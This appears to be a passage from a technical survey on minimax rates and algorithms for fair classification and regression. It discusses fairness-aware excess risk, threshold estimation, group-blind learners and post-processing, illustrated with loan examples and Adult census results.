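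The lower bound also applies to learners that add artificial data. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) defines a minimax error for the gap in equal opportunity, and the definition includes learners that balance the groups with generated cases. These learners use only the n real cases and some random numbers, so generating cases cannot take them below the bound.

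### Fairness-aware excess risk

Excess risk, another name for generalisation regret, can be negative if the learner is less fair than the comparator. Zeng and colleagues correct for this by adding a penalty of λ for each unit by which the learner's gap exceeds the slack. They call the result the fairness-aware excess risk.

An equivalent formula shows why it is never negative. Let T_g be the best fair threshold for group g, p_g the group's share of applicants, and ρ an applicant's chance of repaying. If π and π* are the probabilities of a loan under the learner's policy and the best fair policy, the measure is

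2 Σ_g p_g E[ |ρ − T_g| · |π − π*| ].

Each disagreement with the best fair policy adds to the measure an amount proportional to the applicant's distance from the fair threshold. If the fairness constraint doesn't bind, the threshold is ½ and the measure equals ordinary excess risk.

In the earlier example with evenly spread ρ, exact parity requires thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. A learner that uses ½ for both groups errs on 28.75% of applicants, compared with 30% for the best fair policy, so its excess risk is −1.25 percentage points. Its gap of 0.25, multiplied by λ = 0.1, adds 2.5 points, so its fairness-aware excess risk is 1.25 points.

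*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) uses the same measure for data that consist of curves, such as an account balance over time. But Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, object that the measure can understate how hard fair learning is, because it also gives credit for unused slack. With a slack of 0.05, a learner with exact parity misclassifies 0.45 percentage points more applicants than the best permitted policy. Its fairness-aware excess risk is only 0.05 points, because the measure subtracts a credit of 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.40 points. A lender that has to stay within the slack gains nothing from this credit.

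### When the constraint slows learning

Zeng and colleagues study statistical parity between two groups, with a lender that may use the group. Several policies can share the lowest unconstrained error rate, because granting or refusing a loan makes no difference when ρ is exactly ½. This leads to three cases:

- If all of these policies have gaps within the slack, the constraint has no effect.
- If only some of them do, the lender can satisfy the constraint by choosing the right decisions for applicants with ρ = ½, which does not reduce accuracy.
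- If none of them do, the lender has to move the thresholds, and must estimate from the data how far.

The minimax rate depends on three assumptions about the population. First, ρ is a smooth function of d continuous features, with smoothness β. For β = 1, this means that the difference in ρ between two applicants is at most proportional to the distance between their features. Second, the density of applicants has fixed upper and lower limits wherever there are any applicants. Third, the share of applicants with ρ within ε of the fair threshold is of order ε^γ, so a large γ means that there are few borderline applicants. In the example with evenly spread ρ, γ is 1. (The paper prints the lower limit on this share with exponent 1/γ, which would contradict the upper limit when γ is above 1. The rates require γ.)

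A rough calculation gives the exponents:

1. To estimate ρ for one applicant, the lender averages over similar past applicants. Including less similar ones reduces noise but adds bias, and the best compromise leaves an error of about e = n^(−β/(2β+d)).
2. This error changes decisions only for applicants within about e of the threshold. Their share is about e^γ, and each adds at most about e to the measure, for a total of e^(γ+1).
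3. The lender also has to estimate the threshold. The gap in the training data is off by about 1/√n, and moving the threshold by ε changes the gap by about ε^γ. The threshold is therefore off by about n^(−1/(2γ)), which adds this amount to the power γ + 1.

Zeng and colleagues prove that if the constraint binds and γβ is at most d, the fairness-aware excess risk of any learner is, in the worst case, at least of order

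n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)).

The left term is the rate for ordinary classification. The right term comes from estimating the threshold and exists only because of the fairness constraint. The proof that this term is unavoidable uses two populations that need different thresholds but produce very similar data.

The table gives both terms for a million training cases, four features and β = 1, ignoring constants. The figures are extra mistakes per million applicants, including the penalty for unfairness.

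| γ | Ordinary classification | Estimating the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 178 |

When γ is 1, the constraint makes learning almost no harder. When few applicants are borderline, ordinary classification is easy, but the fair threshold is hard to locate because moving it barely changes the approval rates. The threshold term is the larger one if γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β), which is 3 here.

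The threshold term disappears if many applicants have the same ρ and the gap jumps past the slack when the threshold reaches that value, because the lender can tell from the jump where the threshold should be.

### An algorithm that attains the bound

Zeng and colleagues' algorithm, FairBayes-DDP+, matches the lower bound up to a constant. It has three steps:

1. It estimates ρ separately for each group by local polynomial regression, which fits a polynomial to the past cases most similar to the applicant.
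2. It raises λ from zero until the gap in the training data falls to the slack. It also finds the λ for a slightly larger and a slightly smaller gap. If either is almost the same as the original λ, the gap probably jumps there, and the algorithm uses that value instead.
3. It treats applicants very close to the threshold as ties and grants loans to a random share of them, chosen to bring the gap to the slack.

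With high probability, the resulting gap exceeds the slack by at most order 1/√n. In a simulation with two features and a slack of zero, increasing the training data from 100 to 12,800 cases reduced the fairness-aware excess risk from 0.041 to 0.002 and the gap from 0.066 to 0.010.

On the Adult census data, also with a slack of zero, the algorithm was 79.1% accurate and had a gap of 0.008. Two other methods that correct a trained model did about equally well. Two methods that encourage fairness during training left gaps of 0.039 and 0.055.

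### Staying within the slack in finite samples

A regulator might not accept a gap that exceeds the slack by an unknown multiple of 1/√n. Hou and Zhang therefore require the gap to be within the slack s with probability at least 1 − δ, for any population and without requiring n to be large. Their main results concern equal opportunity between two groups, so the gap is now the difference between the two groups' approval rates among repayers.

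Their algorithm trains a model on one part of the data to estimate ρ. On the other part, the calibration data, it chooses only the penalty λ. It picks the smallest λ that brings the gap down to s − ε, where ε is a safety margin. Since λ is the only thing that varies, the classifiers it chooses from have VC dimension at most 2, however complex the trained model is. The margin therefore depends only on δ and the number m_g of repayers from each group in the calibration data:

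ε = Σ_g [ 72 √(2 ln(4e²)/m_g) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2m_g)) ].

For a lender that is allowed to use group membership, the guarantee requires s to be at least 2ε. With s = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this takes about 57 million repayers from each group. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the smallest possible margin, and its 1/√m_g rate of decrease is what matters for the theory.

The safety margin reduces accuracy because each unit of unused slack adds about λ to the error rate. If the two parts of the data are of similar size, the ordinary excess risk of their group-aware classifier is at most of order

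λ/√n + n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)),

up to logarithmic factors. This assumes smoothness and margin conditions similar to those of Zeng and colleagues, and that the unconstrained classifier's gap is not too close to s.

Hou and Zhang's lower bound for group-aware learners contains only the term on the right. They prove it with populations in which the group is independent of everything else, so the constraint has no effect. The difference between the upper and lower bounds, λ/√n, matters only if 2βγ exceeds d. If λ is treated as a constant, the upper bound for the last row of the table above is 1,000 extra mistakes per million applicants and the lower bound is 10. They conjecture that the upper bound is tight, but say that a proof may need new techniques.

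With more than two groups, they compare their classifier only with the best one under a smaller fairness slack, so the minimax rate relative to the best classifier under the original slack remains open.

### The cost of group-blindness

A lender or other decision-maker may not be allowed to use a person's group. Hou and Zhang note, for example, that the US Supreme Court has banned the use of race in college admissions. A group-blind learner may still use the groups recorded in its training data, but it has to infer a new applicant's group from the features.

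Let q(x) be the share of group 1 among repayers with features x, and let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of all applicants who are repayers from groups 1 and 0. The best group-blind policy under equal opportunity grants a loan if

ρ(x) > 1/(2 − λb(x)), where b(x) = q(x)/r₁ − (1 − q(x))/r₀.

If the features reveal little about the group, b(x) is close to zero, so the lender needs a large λ to change its decisions. Suppose the groups are equally large and half of each would repay, so r₁ and r₀ are both ¼. For an applicant known to be from group 1, b is 4, and a λ of 0.083 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. If q is 55%, b is only 0.4, and the same change requires a λ of 0.83.

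A large λ also magnifies the effect of errors in inferring the group. If the lender estimates q at 57% instead of 55%, the threshold becomes 0.65 instead of 0.6, and if it estimates 53%, the threshold becomes 0.56.

Hou and Zhang prove that the excess risk of any group-blind learner is, in the worst case, at least of order

λ/√n + (λ n^(−β_A/(2β_A+d)))^(1+γ) + ((1 + λ) n^(−β/(2β+d)))^(1+γ),

where β_A is the smoothness of q. The middle term comes from inferring the group and does not appear for group-aware learners. Their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors unless the slack is below order 1/√n.

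The term λ/√n is unavoidable because some pairs of populations are hard to distinguish using n cases, yet every group-blind classifier has slightly different gaps in the two. A classifier with a gap of s in one population has a gap of about s − c/√n in the other, for some constant c. A learner that must keep its gaps within the slack in both populations therefore has to leave some of the slack unused in the one with the smaller gaps.

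λ never exceeds 1 for a group-aware lender, but it can be of order 1/s for a group-blind one. Tightening the slack can therefore make learning harder, even though it leaves fewer policies to choose from. With a million cases, four features and β_A = 1, n^(−β_A/(2β_A+d)) is 0.1. Ignoring constants, once the slack falls to about 0.1, no group-blind learner can keep its excess risk small in every population.

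### Results on simulated and census data

Hou and Zhang's simulations show how much accuracy the best fair policy loses and how much error learning adds. The table gives error rates for five features, with 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for calibration.

| Slack | Group-aware, best possible | Group-aware, learned | Group-blind, best possible | Group-blind, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.5% | 17.0% | 21.7% | 25.3% |
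| 0.08 | 16.1% | 18.3% | 26.3% | 31.2% |

Tightening the fairness slack from 0.20 to 0.08 raises the lowest possible error rate for group-blind classifiers by 4.6 percentage points. The excess error above that minimum also grows, from 3.6 to 4.9 points. For group-aware classifiers, the lowest possible error rate rises by 0.6 points and the excess by 0.7.

The experiment on the Adult census data used 16,000 cases for training, 16,000 for calibration and the rest for testing. It was run 100 times with δ = 5%, so the gap should have stayed within the slack in about 95 runs.

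| Slack | Average gap, group-aware | 95th percentile, group-aware | Average gap, group-blind | 95th percentile, group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| 0.06 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.037 | 0.077 |
| 0.08 | 0.053 | 0.112 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.120 |

The average gap was always within the slack, but the 95th percentile exceeded it in every row, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Hou and Zhang call this approximate control. They had replaced the safety margin in the theorem with a much smaller one, so the guarantee didn't apply. With 16,000 calibration cases, the theorem's margin would be above 4 even if everyone had a high income and the groups were equally large, while a gap can never exceed 1. Some of the excess may also come from error in measuring the gap on the test data.

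The method still controlled the gap better than the plug-in rule from *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints*, whose gap had a 95th percentile of about 0.115 with a slack of 0.04. Group-blindness made almost no difference to accuracy on Adult, perhaps because features such as marital status reveal a lot about gender. The error rate was between 15.0% and 15.1% throughout.

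### Correcting an optimal regression estimate

In regression, the learner predicts a number, such as the proportion of a loan that an applicant will repay. Statistical parity then requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Fukuchi (2025) proves in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* that a lender can often get an optimal fair predictor by correcting an optimal ordinary one.

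The method uses half the data to estimate the best ordinary prediction in each group. It uses the other half to learn how to move each group's predictions to a common distribution while preserving the order within the group. Suppose the 70th percentile of predictions is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and the groups have equal weight. Applicants at the 70th percentile of either group then get a prediction of 0.7.

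Fair regression is at least as hard as ordinary regression in a single group with n cases. The two parts of Fukuchi's upper bound are a constant times the average error of the ordinary predictions and the error in estimating the correction. The corrected predictor therefore attains the optimal rate whenever ordinary regression is harder than estimating the correction. This is common when there are many features, because the correction works only on the prediction, which is a single number.

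For example, with smoothness β and d relevant features, the squared error of ordinary regression falls like n^(−2β/(2β+d)). (Fukuchi's example leaves out the 2 in the numerator.) If the correction has the same smoothness, its error falls like n^(−2β/(2β+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With β = 2, four features and a million cases, and ignoring constants, the regression error is 0.001 and the correction error is 0.000016.

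The result has several conditions:

- Each group has enough training cases relative to its weight in the error measure.
- The learner doesn't know in advance how outcomes depend on features or how the groups differ, and any average of two possible regression functions is also possible.
- The correction stretches or compresses differences between predictions by at most a constant factor.
- The best ordinary predictions in each group have a density and satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which rules out predictions that fall into separate clusters.

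Fukuchi guarantees exact parity only in the limit of unlimited data, and notes that finding the correction may be computationally difficult. The method also requires each new applicant's group as input.

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, require parity only at chosen points, such as the score needed for a loan. They too correct a trained predictor and need to know each new applicant's group. Their correction uses N cases without known outcomes and rounds predictions to K possible values. The expected violation is at most of order 1/√N + K²/N, however inaccurate the original predictor is. With 10,000 cases and ignoring constants, this bound is 0.02 for K = 10 but 1.01 for K = 100, which is too large to guarantee anything.

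For classification, there seems to be no equally general theorem. Starting from an optimal ordinary classifier is not enough, because it only has to separate applicants with ρ above ½ from those below, while the fair threshold may be 0.6. If it outputs only yes or no, its output may also lack the information that the correction needs, as in the earlier example where correcting the most accurate rule produced a coin toss.

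Some narrower results apply to models that estimate probabilities. FairBayes-DDP+ and Hou and Zhang's algorithm both correct such estimates and attain optimal rates in the settings described above. Hou and Zhang also bound the excess risk for any trained model, but the bound depends on the largest error in the model's estimated probabilities for any applicant, so a low average error is not enough to make it small. For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove a similar upper bound on unfairness that depends on how accurately the model estimates both the class and the group.
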